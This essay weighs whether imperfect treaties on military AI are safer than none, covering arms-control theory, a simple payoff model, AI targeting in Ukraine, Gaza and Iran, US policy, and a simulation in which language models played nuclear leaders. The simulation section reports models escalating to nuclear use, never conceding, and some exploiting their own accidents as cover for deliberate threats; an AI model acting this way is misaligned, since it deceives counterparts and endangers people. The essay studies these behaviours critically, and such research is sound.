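# Military AI: is having no agreed limits more destabilising than having imperfect treaties?

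## What is being compared, and what "destabilising" means

Military AI means the AI systems that armed forces use for anything from logistics and intelligence to targeting and weapons. Most of the diplomatic argument concerns two kinds. An autonomous weapon system selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone activates it. A decision-support system is software that recommends targets or actions to a person, who formally decides. The main forum for autonomous weapons is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a UN body that decides by consensus, so a single state can block a text.

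Some people argue that military competition in AI without agreed rules is more dangerous than weakly enforced agreements. Critics reply that states would evade such agreements, that only honest states would keep them, or that they would freeze an unequal distribution of power. The dispute covers every agreed constraint, meaning any limit that two or more states accept together, whether it is a treaty or protocol that binds them under international law or a political promise.

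The effect of a treaty is the difference between what happened under it and what would probably have happened without it. Compliance can be a misleading measure of this, because a treaty that several members broke may still have made the world safer, while one that everyone kept may have changed nothing if nobody wanted the weapon.

### The claim and its critics

The argument for imperfect limits starts from uncertainty. A state that cannot predict what a rival's software will do has to plan and build for the worst, and it hands more decisions to machines because the rival may be doing the same. In a confrontation, its officers have no shared rule for telling a malfunction from an attack. On this view, even an unenforced limit is useful because it gives both sides a common idea of what counts as a violation.

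Some historical evidence supports this. *Arms Control for Artificial Intelligence* (Lamberth and Scharre, 2023) cites a study by James Morrow of violations of the laws of war in 48 interstate wars between 1900 and 1991. Morrow found that treaties often helped enemies coordinate on whether and how to hold back. But this coordination breaks easily, since he also found that a violation by one side almost always brought violations by the other, and that restraint by one side alone was rare.

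The first worry is evasion, which means secretly breaking an agreement while remaining a party to it. In *The Strategic Logic of the AI Arms Race*, Ferguson (2026) argues that AI treaties would require universal compliance, and that verification (checking that others keep an agreement) is nearly impossible to do reliably because states can conceal or falsify software and training data. Chips, drone designs and open-source models are already widely available. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank sceptical of arms control, adds that the honest side may fail to react, because governments come to value the negotiating process for its own sake. They therefore hesitate to call out cheating and go on observing the agreement themselves. If that is right, a broken treaty can be worse than none, because without a treaty the honest state would have been on its guard.

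Much of Ferguson's argument depends on the word "universal". A global ban on AI-guided drones might need near-universal compliance, but an understanding between the United States and China about how their uncrewed ships behave near each other needs only two parties.

The second worry is that arms control can favour states that are already ahead. Péczeli (2024) observes in *Recalibrating Arms Control for Emerging Technologies* that great powers have often used it to codify their advantages. She means this as a description, and she favours using arms control to manage competition, but a state that is behind could see it as a reason to object. A limit agreed today could preserve the lead of the countries with the most battlefield data, engineers and compute (the chips and data centres used to train and run AI models), while everyone else who signs gives up the chance to catch up. But weaker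 states would not be equal without a treaty either. Ferguson, who opposes these treaties, expects AI to favour major powers strongly over smaller rivals, all else being equal.

### Cooperation between enemies

Much of this repeats an older argument about nuclear weapons. Military policy and disarmament had looked like separate or opposed subjects until 1961, when Thomas Schelling, an economist, and Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control*. The book treated limits on weapons as part of strategy, something a state pursues with its enemies because they share an interest in avoiding certain wars. The Congressional Research Service's *Arms Control and Nonproliferation* draws on this thinking when it defines arms control as "all the forms of military cooperation between potential enemies" that aim to make war less likely, to limit its scope and violence if it comes, and to reduce the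 cost of preparing for it.

That definition does not require fewer weapons. Schelling (1960), in *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, wanted both sides' retaliatory forces to become more secure and less prone to accident. He argued that weapons able to punish a population, but unable to destroy the enemy's missiles, could be safer because they give neither side a reason to shoot first.

Colin Gray, a British-born strategist, gave the opposing view its best-known title with his 1992 book *House of Cards: Why Arms Control Must Fail*. *On Deterrence, Defense and Arms Control* (Payne, 2020), a tribute by a colleague, explains Gray's thesis that the antagonism that makes states need limits on each other's weapons "is the very reason why arms control must fail". Gray argued that once relations are friendly, limits are easy to agree but hardly matter. He concluded that arms control is either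 impossible or unimportant, and called this the arms control paradox. H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable 13-9* (2022) quotes his shorter version, that arms control "works best when least needed". Trachtenberg (2025) still defends the thesis and reuses Gray's subtitle as his title.

The end of the Cold War fits Gray's paradox well. In *Arms Control, Stability, and Causes of War*, Jervis (1991) noted that unprecedented progress in arms control came just as the Soviet system was liberalising, and he doubted that this was an accident. As a general law, though, the paradox is hard to test, because unless hostility and importance are measured beforehand, its defender can call any treaty that held "unimportant" and any treaty that broke "impossible". It also gives little weight to the situation that interested Schelling and Halperin, in which two governments distrust each other and both fear a war that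 neither wants. The United States and the Soviet Union were still firmly enemies when they signed limits on missiles and missile defences in 1972, which shows that such treaties were possible, although scholars dispute how much they achieved.

### Three kinds of instability

People who call something "destabilising" often do not say what they expect to go wrong. This is an old problem, and Gavin (2026) points out in *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* that advocates of "strategic stability" never agreed on a definition of it. For military AI, "destabilising" can refer to three different dangers.

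Crisis stability is a condition in which neither side in a confrontation gains by striking first or acting in haste. Jervis explains that it can fail even when both sides prefer peace. If war looks likely and whichever side strikes first would do much better in it, a peaceful state may attack because it expects to be attacked otherwise. Its rival sees the preparations and reasons the same way. Schelling called this the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. In the standard account, crisis stability depends on the advantage of striking first and the perceived likelihood of war. Jervis adds a third factor, how well a state expects to do if peace lasts. A contented state may hold back even when striking first would give it an advantage, while a state that expects to decline may attack for a slight edge. An unequal treaty can therefore damage crisis stability without changing any weapons if it convinces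 the lower-ranked powers that they have nothing to gain from peace.

Arms race stability exists when neither side feels driven by the other's buildup to build more weapons. It can be absent for years without a crisis. Gavin describes the usual mechanism, in which rivals sometimes accumulate weapons more because they fear falling behind than because they think they need them.

Inadvertent escalation occurs when a conflict grows through error, misreading or automated reaction, against leaders' wishes. During the Cuban missile crisis of 1962, a local Soviet officer shot down an American U-2 spy plane against Moscow's wishes. According to Jervis, that incident convinced President Kennedy that the confrontation was too dangerous to continue.

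A policy can improve one of these and worsen another. Schelling's *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960) gives a worked example. Suppose a state needs 100 missiles left after an attack to retaliate properly, and each attacking missile has an even chance of destroying one on the ground.

| Missiles the defender owns | Share the attacker must destroy | Missiles the attacker must fire |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | just over half | just over 200 |
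| 400 | over three-quarters | over 800 |
| 800 | over seven-eighths | over 2,400 |

One shot at every target halves the defending force, and each further round halves what remains. If a treaty holds both sides to 200 each, an attacker has almost enough for a successful first strike, whereas at 800 each it has a third of what it needs. The lower cap does more to end the arms race but makes a crisis more dangerous.

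Lamberth and Scharre consider devices that would sit on military AI systems and alert inspectors whenever the software changed. In ordinary times, these devices could ease the arms race by reassuring rivals. On the eve of a conflict, however, an update meant only to improve performance could trigger an alert and persuade other states that the country that made it had broken the agreement.

Feeling safer can also encourage leaders to take risks. Confidence-building measures, such as hotlines or notifications, lower the risk of misreading without limiting weapons, and are the least controversial kind of agreement. Yet Schelling and Halperin, in a passage Jervis quotes, conceded that if fear of total war restrains small wars, agreements that reduce that fear "may end up making local war more likely". They thought this could be a reasonable trade-off. Jervis goes further, arguing that leaders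 who believe crises are quite safe will feel freer to provoke them.

It is unclear how much weight inadvertent escalation should get, because Gavin finds little historical evidence that accidents, surprise attacks or runaway escalation have been the main causes of modern wars. He writes that most historians now see the First World War as the product of deliberate politics rather than of mobilisation timetables. The most intense arms race of the mid-nineteenth century, between the British and French navies, did not lead to war between them. Jervis could hardly find one war that both sides would have called off immediately after it began if they could have returned to the previous status quo.

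This is evidence against treating an accidental AI war as the default expectation. It is not conclusive, because the record covers wars in which people made the decisions, usually over days or weeks, and it omits near misses. The sceptics' stronger argument is that if political conflict causes most wars, a rule about software can remove only part of the danger.

### No AI treaty does not mean no law

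The laws of war already apply to military AI, because they govern attacks whatever the weapon. Commanders must distinguish combatants from civilians and take feasible precautions. They may not launch an attack if they expect civilian harm excessive in relation to the military advantage. Article 36 of the 1977 First Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions also requires parties to the protocol to determine whether a new weapon would break international law. The United States never ratified the protocol, but it reviews its weapons under its own policy.

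The realistic alternative to an AI treaty is existing law plus whatever rules each government imposes on itself. Together, these address civilian harm directly, but they do not limit how many autonomous systems a state may build, slow an automated exchange of fire between two navies, or give rivals access to the reviews each state conducts for itself. A new agreement could therefore add more to crisis and arms race stability than to the basic protection of civilians, although it could make that protection more specific.

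General rules have also failed when technology developed in ways their drafters did not foresee. Lamberth and Scharre give two examples. The Hague Convention of 1907 prohibited bombing "undefended" cities, on the mistaken assumption that air defences would be effective against bombers. The ban on poison gas before the First World War covered only gas from projectiles, so Germany stayed within the letter of the rule when it released chlorine from canisters at Ypres. The CCW's protocol on blinding lasers instead bans lasers specifically designed to cause permanent blindness, whatever their power, and Lamberth and Scharre judge it a success so far.

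### Four ways to be imperfect

An imperfect treaty has at least one of four flaws: its members cannot verify compliance, some evade its limits, key states stay outside it, or its terms are unequal. Many treaties have several of these flaws, but each does different damage. Members of an unverified treaty may all be complying, but they cannot be sure. Evasion is worse because it creates false confidence. A state that refuses to join deceives nobody, and members can plan around its absence. Unequal terms can cause resentment even when inspections find full compliance.

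States also sometimes sign arms agreements and then fail to ratify them. *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) counts 33 such states for the Arms Trade Treaty, though it notes that current UN records give 25. It found no statistically significant relationship between intrusive verification and failure to ratify, and the weak correlation linked more intrusive verification with fewer failures. That is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants inspections, but negotiators tend to drop terms that they expect parliaments to reject, so the demanding treaties that reach signature are not a fair sample of demanding treaties.

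Agreements without any checking are common. *What 80 Years of Arms Control Teaches Us About Military AI* (Wan, Tefera and colleagues, 2026) sorts 128 agreements from 1817 to 2021 into four levels of oversight. The agreements come from an Uppsala University database described in the Alva Myrdal Centre's *Data on Nuclear Rivalries, Negotiations, and Agreements*. At the top level, an independent body has access rights and can confirm what states report. At the second, states report on themselves and nobody checks. At the third, parties can raise concerns but have no binding mechanism. The bottom level has no oversight and contains the most agreements, nearly 40% of the total. States made 17 new verified agreements in the 1990s and none in the 2000s.

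These figures need careful handling. They come from a blog post that followed a two-day research sprint in April 2026. The post's heading applies the 40% to "regulated weapons", but its text applies it to agreements. The count gives a minor regional accord the same weight as a treaty between nuclear superpowers. The top category also includes agreements that don't meet its definition. Wan and colleagues put the SALT, INF and START treaties on Soviet and American missiles there, but under SALT the two governments relied on their own intelligence, and under INF they inspected each other.

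*How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?* (Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari, 2026) offers a rough check using the same database. It covers 99 verification mechanisms in 33 treaties between 1959 and 2015. If the coding is comparable, about a quarter of the 128 agreements had mechanisms for verifying compliance.

The 40% figure measures how states write agreements, not whether they keep them. Lamberth and Scharre count the bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions among the treaties that succeeded without formal inspections. An AI agreement without verification would be ordinary by historical standards, but that does not establish whether it would be useful.

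### When is a leaky treaty worth signing?

A small game can make the worry about evasion more exact. It models the security dilemma, in which the steps a state takes to protect itself make others less secure. Two states, A and B, each choose between restraint and racing. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| | B restrains itself | B races, openly or by cheating |
|---|---|---|
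| **A restrains itself** | 3, 3 | 0, *t* |
| **A races** | *t*, 0 | 1, 1 |

The numbers are illustrative. Both states prefer mutual restraint (3 each) to open racing (1 each), and the worst result for a state is to hold back while its rival cheats (0). A state that cheats while its rival holds back gets *t*. If *t* is above 3, each state does better by racing whatever the other does, which is the prisoner's dilemma. If *t* is below 3, a state has reason to cheat only if it doubts that its rival will hold back.

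Now take an honest state A that is deciding whether to sign, and let *q* be the probability that B cheats. With a treaty, A gets 3 with probability 1 − *q* and 0 with probability *q*, so its expected payoff is 3(1 − *q*). Without one, it gets 1. The treaty is at least as good when

3(1 − *q*) ≥ 1, that is, when *q* ≤ 2/3.

On these numbers, A should sign even if B is more likely than not to cheat. This result depends on the assumption that being cheated is only slightly worse for A than racing. Suppose instead that a hidden breakthrough would let B disable A's forces, so that being cheated gives A a payoff of −10. The condition becomes 3(1 − *q*) − 10*q* ≥ 1, and A should sign only if *q* is at most 2/13, or about 15%.

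In general, if mutual restraint is worth *R*, open racing *P* and being cheated *S*, the treaty breaks even at *q* = (*R* − *P*)/(*R* − *S*). Much of the disagreement is over these values. Critics of AI treaties think *S* is terrible, while supporters think *P* is terrible too, because an open race could end in a war that nobody wanted. The break-even point depends on both, so neither side can settle the question by citing only one. If *S* stays at −10 but *P* is −5 instead of 1, the break-even *q* rises from 2/13 to 8/13, about 62%.

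The game leaves out that states meet repeatedly and can retaliate, that cheating comes in degrees, and that there are usually more than two players. The probability *q* is not fixed either, since inspections can deter cheating by raising the odds of getting caught. An honest state can also hedge by continuing some research within the treaty's limits, so that the other side's cheating does less harm.

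The calculation's largest omission is stability, which a state's payoff does not measure. A state that pulls far ahead may get a high payoff while its frightened rival considers striking before it is too late. A state whose rival cheats may be worse off, yet peace may still hold, particularly if the state never finds out. The calculation shows when an honest government should sign, but not whether signing makes war less likely.

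### What makes limits hold

Drawing on the history of arms control, Lamberth and Scharre divide their answer into desirability and feasibility. Desirability depends on how a weapon's military value compares with its perceived horribleness, a term they use broadly to cover weapons that are inhumane, indiscriminate or destabilising. Nuclear weapons are far more horrible than chemical ones, yet most states have given up chemical weapons while nuclear disarmament remains out of reach. They attribute the difference to military value and conclude that arms control succeeds most often for weapons that are not especially valuable, a conclusion Gray would have readily accepted.

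The feasibility of a limit depends on whether the line is clear, whether states can keep to it, whether they can verify that others do, and how many countries have to take part. The difficulty of keeping to a limit is easy to underrate. Britain and Germany both began the Second World War hoping to avoid bombing each other's cities, and for a while they did. In August 1940 German crews flew off course and bombed central London by mistake. Britain retaliated by bombing Berlin, Hitler ordered the Blitz, and the restraint ended. A limit on autonomous weapons faces the same problem if states can mistake a malfunction for a deliberate violation.

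In this account, it matters little whether an agreement is legally binding. States have broken binding treaties and kept informal understandings, and they usually hold back because they fear a rival will respond in kind. Lamberth and Scharre also argue that partly successful agreements can still improve stability and reduce suffering, which is close to the claim at issue. Their evidence is a set of historical examples rather than a systematic comparison, and their argument risks being circular, because it is easy to decide that a weapon had little military value after states have agreed to give it up.

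AI scores badly on several of these tests. It is a general-purpose technology with many civilian uses, nobody yet knows which military uses will matter most, and an intelligent weapon can look the same as an unintelligent one. A state could pass an inspection and then update its software after the inspectors left. Lamberth and Scharre suggest regulating what outsiders can see or count: a drone's size and payload, a vessel's behaviour near other ships, or the large stocks of chips needed to train an advanced model. They consider a ban on all military AI unworkable, but find limits on particular uses more plausible, and sometimes easier to agree before armed forces rely on the system.

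## AI in targeting and drones in the wars of 2022 to 2026

Armed forces used AI heavily in Ukraine, Gaza and Iran with no AI-specific agreement in force, so only the laws of war and each government's own rules restrained them. Nobody can observe the same wars with such an agreement in force, so any comparison between the two situations is uncertain.

### Ukraine: software for the last stretch of flight

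Most small attack drones in Ukraine depend on a radio link. A pilot steers by watching the drone's video feed, and jamming often cuts that feed in the final seconds, when the drone is low and close to its target. The usual remedy is terminal guidance. The pilot flies the drone to the area, picks out a vehicle or position on the screen and locks on. A small onboard computer then tracks the target and steers the drone into it, even if the link fails.

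A drone with terminal guidance is not an autonomous weapon system, because the pilot chooses the target, although nobody can call the drone back once it loses its link to the pilot. In 2023 the developer of Ukraine's Saker Scout drone told New Scientist that it had carried out fully autonomous attacks on a small scale, but the evidence for these attacks is much weaker than the evidence for terminal guidance.

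Kateryna Bondar, an analyst at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), estimated in 2025 that autonomous guidance raised the share of drones that hit their targets from 10–20% to about 70–80%. At the midpoints of those ranges, each hit takes one or two drones instead of six or seven. She also found that only about 10,000 of the nearly two million drones Ukraine bought in 2024 were AI-guided. The numbers then grew quickly, and in July 2025 the drone-software company Auterion announced a Pentagon-funded contract to supply 33,000 guidance kits. Much less is known about how often the software locks on to the wrong target.

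### Gaza: lists of buildings and people

The Israeli military has used software to propose targets far from the front line. One system, the Gospel, recommends buildings to strike. Aviv Kochavi, who led the military until January 2023, said it produced 100 targets a day during the fighting of 2021, whereas analysts had previously produced about 50 a year in Gaza.

In April 2024 the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call described a second system, Lavender, drawing on interviews with six unnamed intelligence officers. According to the officers, Lavender used surveillance data to score residents of Gaza from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be militants. Commanders set the cut-off score for a list of suspected militants, which at one point early in the war held as many as 37,000 people. Another tool sent an alert when a listed man entered his home, and an officer then approved the strike.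 Officers said they often spent about 20 seconds on a name, mainly to check that the target was male.

The same officers said the military had checked a sample by hand and found about 90% of the names correct. If that rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people were on it by mistake. The Israeli military rejects this account. It says Lavender is a database for cross-referencing intelligence, that the military does not use an AI system to identify militants, and that analysts examine each target independently.

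Even if the officers are right, commanders made the most important choices: where to set the cut-off, how long a review should take, and how many civilians they would accept killing along with a junior militant, which the officers put at up to 15 or 20. Software made it practical to apply those choices to tens of thousands of people.

### Iran: the Maven Smart System

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. American forces relied on the Maven Smart System, decision-support software built by the data company Palantir. It grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to find objects in drone video. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains how it works. The software combines satellite images, drone video, radar, intercepted signals and documents on one map. Image-recognition models draw a yellow box around each possible target.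 An operator selects one, compares the time, distance and fuel for each aircraft or missile that could reach it, orders the strike, and watches the result on the same screen.

Defense One's *What the Claude AI chatbot really does for CENTCOM* (2026) places this within a longer American procedure:

1. A commander asks for options.
2. Intelligence staff assemble a database of possible targets and a "no-strike" list of places such as schools.
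3. A specialist matches targets to munitions.
4. A lawyer advises on the consequences.
5. Planners turn the database into a war plan.
6. Operations staff issue orders to the units.

Maven shortens several of these stages, but Pentagon policy still requires people to select every target. Accounts differ on the role of Claude, a language model made by Anthropic. The Decoder reports that it suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. Defense One describes it as an add-on that helps other modules work together, and The New York Times (2026) reports that it does not create targets directly.

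The scale is better established. CSIS reports more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the Iran war, ten times what was possible before Maven. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites a White House count of more than 13,000 in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

How much checking each target received is harder to establish. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an American army corps using Maven matched the output of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people instead of more than 2,000. Much of the saving could have come from automating data collection. Drew Cukor, Project Maven's founding director, says that before such tools his people spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. But taken literally, these figures imply that the staff time spent analysing each target also fell by two-thirds, from 3% of the original total to 1%, even if software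 did all the collecting. Both figures are rough, and they describe different organisations, but they give some reason to doubt CSIS's conclusion that Maven speeds up decisions "without sacrificing analytical rigor or judgment quality".

### What went wrong in Minab

On the first day of the war, American Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Counts of the dead run from about 150 to 182, most of them children. The school stood beside a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards and had once been inside its perimeter. Livingstone (2026) reported in *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon’s AI targeting push* that a wall had separated the two since some time between 2013 and 2016.

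The American target database still listed the building as military. An analyst had noticed the change in 2019 but recorded it in a system not connected to the main intelligence database. The error predated the war by years and did not come from an algorithm. In March, officials told The New York Times that new technology was an unlikely cause. Albergotti (2026) reported in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* that the base had probably been on a list compiled over decades by Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East. His sources thought that using AI to compare old and new satellite images might have caught the mistake.

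Later reporting added two failures closer to the strike. Cohen, in *US military hasn’t conducted standard review of intelligence*, wrote for CNN that senior commanders rushing to supply targets at the start of the war bypassed alerts in the Pentagon's target software that some intelligence was badly out of date. They did so for "expediency". In September, American media described the unreleased findings of Pentagon investigators, who listed over-reliance on AI among the causes. According to a summary by China's state broadcaster CCTV, *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), some Central Command staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in the intelligence.

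Staff cuts may also have mattered. The Public's Radio reported that Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had made a 90% cut to the teams that help commanders avoid civilian harm. A former official told Ynetnews that the cuts stopped work on updating the no-strike list (*Outdated intel likely led US to carry out deadly strike*).

This evidence suggests that people created the error and overrode a warning about it, while some of them assumed that software was doing a check it was not doing. It does not support the headline *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), and the article itself lists flawed intelligence, old images and staff cuts alongside AI. Wan and colleagues also make Maven more central than the evidence allows in their study of arms agreements, discussed earlier. It remains unclear whether a slower campaign would have spared the school.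 Staff would have had more time to re-examine the database entry, but it could still have led to the same strike a week later.

The investigating officer submitted a first report in April, but by early July the military had not ordered the full intelligence review that normally follows a notable strike. A US official told CNN that the independent investigation replaced that review. The Pentagon had still not released its findings in late November, according to *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026). Until it does, the claim of over-reliance rests on unnamed officials.

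### Is there an AI arms race?

The claim that unlimited competition is dangerous depends on showing how rivalry makes armies use AI worse, not only that they use it. In *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory* (Scharre, 2021), Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, separated this mechanism from the popular idea of an arms race. He used the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition, which requires two or more comparable rivals to increase military spending at abnormal rates because of each other. Spending normally grew by 4–5% a year after inflation, but in an arms race it grew by more than 10% and sometimes by 20–25%.

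One estimate put American defence research on AI at $5 billion in 2020, only about 0.7% of the defence budget. Scharre argued that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a missile, and that most private investment in it is unrelated to weapons.

Spending has risen since. The Pentagon's budget request for 2026 included $13.4 billion for autonomy and autonomous systems. Compared with the 2020 estimate, that would be growth of about 18% a year before inflation, but the two figures cover different categories. For 2027 the Pentagon asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and one related system alone. Wallace's test, however, concerns total military spending by both rivals. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute put growth in 2024 at 5.7% for the United States and 7% for China, which is fast but below his threshold. President Trump's call in January 2026 for a $1.5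 trillion defence budget in 2027 would put American growth far above it, though much of that money would go to ships, missiles and missile defence. Scharre's conclusion is therefore weaker than it was in 2021, but the available measurements still don't establish that there is an "AI arms race".

Scharre thinks that believing in a race can do harm whether or not the race exists, so the definition of a race matters less than it seems to. He says each side may automate more battlefield decisions to keep up with the other's speed, until events move faster than leaders can control them. He also says procurement officials who fear falling behind may field systems before testing them properly.

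His main example of skipped tests is the V-22 Osprey, an aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under schedule pressure, the programme ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous airflow condition. That condition later caused a crash that killed 19 service members in April 2000. The case shows that armed forces cut corners, but not that competition with rivals makes them do it. The programme manager blamed a funding deadline, which an arms agreement would not have changed.

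### Does rivalry reduce testing and human control?

The war in Ukraine is the best evidence that combat leads armies to remove people from decisions. Each side jams the other's drones, so each gains by making its own drones less dependent on pilots. Jamming would create this incentive even if the enemy had no autonomous drones. If both armies agreed to keep a pilot in contact with each drone throughout an attack, they would have to accept many more misses.

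Gaza and Iran fit the theory less well, because neither Hamas nor Iran was competing with its opponent in AI-assisted targeting. Israel and the United States still shortened their target reviews because they wanted to hit more targets sooner. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of US Central Command, said that AI tools helped his leaders decide "faster than the enemy can react". Militaries have long had that aim, and a treaty between Washington and Beijing would not remove it in a war against a weaker state.

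Rivalry between major powers should show in their peacetime policy, and American policy in 2026 has clearly favoured speed. Hegseth announced an "AI-first" strategy in January. The Pentagon began requiring AI suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models. Anthropic refused to drop its contract limits on fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance, and the Pentagon labelled it a supply-chain risk. Those limits, written by a private company, were among the few outside restraints on the American military's use of AI. A November memo was meant to shorten approvals for weapons that shoot down drones (Vincent, 2026, *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*). Hegseth also proposed an Autonomous Warfare Command, described as the military's twelfth combatant command (Peniston, 2026, *Hegseth plans ‘Autonomous Warfare Command’*). By early December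 an internal memo had set deadlines for establishing it (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*).

The motive is partly competitive. In March, Deputy Secretary Steve Feinberg justified expanding Maven by the need to keep a "decision advantage", which implies a rival. But wartime demand, domestic politics and frustration with slow procurement also contribute, and no public evidence shows that the Pentagon skipped a particular test because it believed that China had done so.

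Commanders also have reason to resist this trend, because they do not want weapons that fail or hit their own troops. According to AGORA, a database of AI legislation, Congress has passed a law requiring the Pentagon to report any waiver of its autonomous-weapons review within 30 days and give reasons. A Senate panel approved further rules on AI and autonomous weapons in 2026, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. Overall, the evidence shows that armed forces under pressure shorten checks. There is weaker evidence that rivals' AI programmes are the main source of that pressure, which matters because an agreement between rivals could relieve only the pressure that their rivalry causes.

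### National rules in place of an agreement

The most developed national policy is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, issued in 2012 and revised in 2023. It requires weapons to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The appropriate level depends on the weapon and how it is used. The directive does not ban autonomous weapons or require a person to approve each attack.

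The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* sets out the technical requirements. A system must keep an engagement within the time, area and other conditions its commander intended. If it cannot, it must stop or ask an operator for further input. If machine learning or anything else changes how the system operates, it must be tested again. Many autonomous weapons also need approval from three senior officials before formal development and again from three before fielding. The deputy secretary of defense can waive this review in cases of "urgent military need".

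Supporters of autonomy had little reason to object to the 2023 revision. Experts told Breaking Defense that it added no major new limits and mainly made a vague process usable, which could encourage project managers to go ahead.

On 5 June 2026, Trump signed a national security memorandum, NSPM-11, which ordered faster adoption of AI and reversed several Biden-era oversight requirements. It gave the Pentagon 90 days to update its directive on autonomous weapons. A week later, Senator Ruben Gallego, a Democrat, wrote to Hegseth about the risks of a revision that shortened testing or limited the judgement of commanders and operators (Gallego, 2026). The memorandum itself required neither. A summary in Small Wars Journal (2026) says that the directive must ensure that autonomous weapons respect the chain of command and that commanders remain personally accountable. *The Pentagon’s Autonomous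 Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) argues for updating the directive's definitions rather than replacing them.

The directive is a weak substitute for an agreement because one government wrote it, can waive it and can rewrite it in three months. DefenseScoop (2026) notes that the Pentagon has said little about which weapons have gone through the review, so a foreign government cannot know how much the directive restrains the Pentagon. Because the directive governs weapons, it largely excludes Maven, a decision-support system that was central to the Iran campaign.

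Neither China nor Russia has published a procedure as detailed as the American one. China has issued position papers on military AI for diplomatic audiences, including one in December 2021, and Russia has told the CCW about a 2022 defence ministry concept that keeps responsibility with people. Each government therefore has to guess at the others' internal controls, and officials who expect the worst can use that guess to argue for loosening controls at home.

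But Minab is a reason not to expect too much from a written rule. Commanders went ahead even though the military's own software had prompted them to recheck old intelligence. An international promise to verify targets would have added little unless someone had the authority and time to stop the strike.

### Harm to civilians and danger between powers

These wars provide much stronger evidence of harm to civilians than of instability between major powers. The public record does not show that an AI error started any of them or drew another major power in. Iran's ambassador to the UN told the Security Council in November that the technology increases the risk of escalation, but he was speaking for one side in the war.

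A targeting mistake can damage relations between powers if it hits the wrong country's property. In May 1999, American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade during NATO's war against Yugoslavia and killed three Chinese journalists. Washington blamed outdated maps and databases. Many Chinese officials did not believe this explanation, and Beijing suspended military contacts. No AI was involved, and the two countries did not fight, but faster targeting from equally poor data would create more chances for this kind of accident.

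The first day of the war in Iran bears more directly on crisis stability. American and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets within 24 hours and killed the supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. A government that expects such an attack has reason to disperse its weapons, let junior commanders fire without orders, or strike first. Schelling called this problem the reciprocal fear of surprise attack. Its role here is an inference from what the strikes achieved, because no public evidence yet shows that another state has changed its plans in response. Airpower and surprise, as well as software, contributed to the strikes' results.

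The rest of the war weakens that inference. By July, Cooper was reportedly telling Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, and in late November Iran was still attacking American forces and tankers in the Strait of Hormuz. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that leaders had "conflated speed/scale with military victory". A government planning an attack might conclude that a fast first strike achieves less than it seems to, but one that fears being attacked may care more about whether its leaders would survive the first day.

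## Experiments with simulated crises

The wars of 2022 to 2026 offer little evidence about how AI would affect a confrontation between major powers. Researchers have therefore looked for evidence in simulated crises, in which language models or people make the decisions.

### Language models as national leaders

In the best-known of these experiments, *AI Arms and Influence*, Kenneth Payne (2026) of King's College London had language models play the leaders of two nuclear powers loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games and each model played itself once, for a total of 21 games and 329 turns.

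On every turn, a model assessed the situation, predicted its opponent's move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which did not have to match the announcement. It had 30 options, from complete surrender to all-out nuclear war, and both sides moved at once. The game also included accidents. When a model chose a nuclear-level action, the program had a 5–15% chance of replacing it with one up to three steps more severe. Only the side that had the accident was told about it.

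Models used tactical nuclear weapons in 95% of the games. They reached all-out nuclear war three times, once because Gemini chose it and twice because an accident escalated a lesser step chosen by GPT-5.2. No model ever chose any of the eight options that involved conceding something. Nuclear threats rarely worked, since opponents de-escalated after only 25% of nuclear-level moves.

The simulation's rules account for much of the 95% figure. Each turn, the side that chose the more severe action gained territory in proportion to the gap in severity, and a side that gained enough territory won outright. Conceding therefore almost guaranteed a loss of territory. In some scenarios, the models were also told that the opportunity might not come again. The figure is a poor guide to how often a model would recommend nuclear use in a real crisis.

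Differences within the experiment are more informative because the scoring was the same throughout. GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in 17% of its open-ended games but in every game with a deadline. Payne cautions that the deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so he could not fully separate the effect of time pressure from that of the scenario. Still, a model that looks restrained in one test may not be in another.

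The accidents are relevant to inadvertent escalation, but Payne set their frequency himself, so the game cannot show how common they would be in a real crisis. Each model could make a public statement every turn, and so could have disclosed an accident, but some treated their own accident as useful cover for a deliberate threat. A hotline helps after a malfunction only if the side responsible wants to admit the malfunction and the other side believes the admission.

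### What newer models have shown

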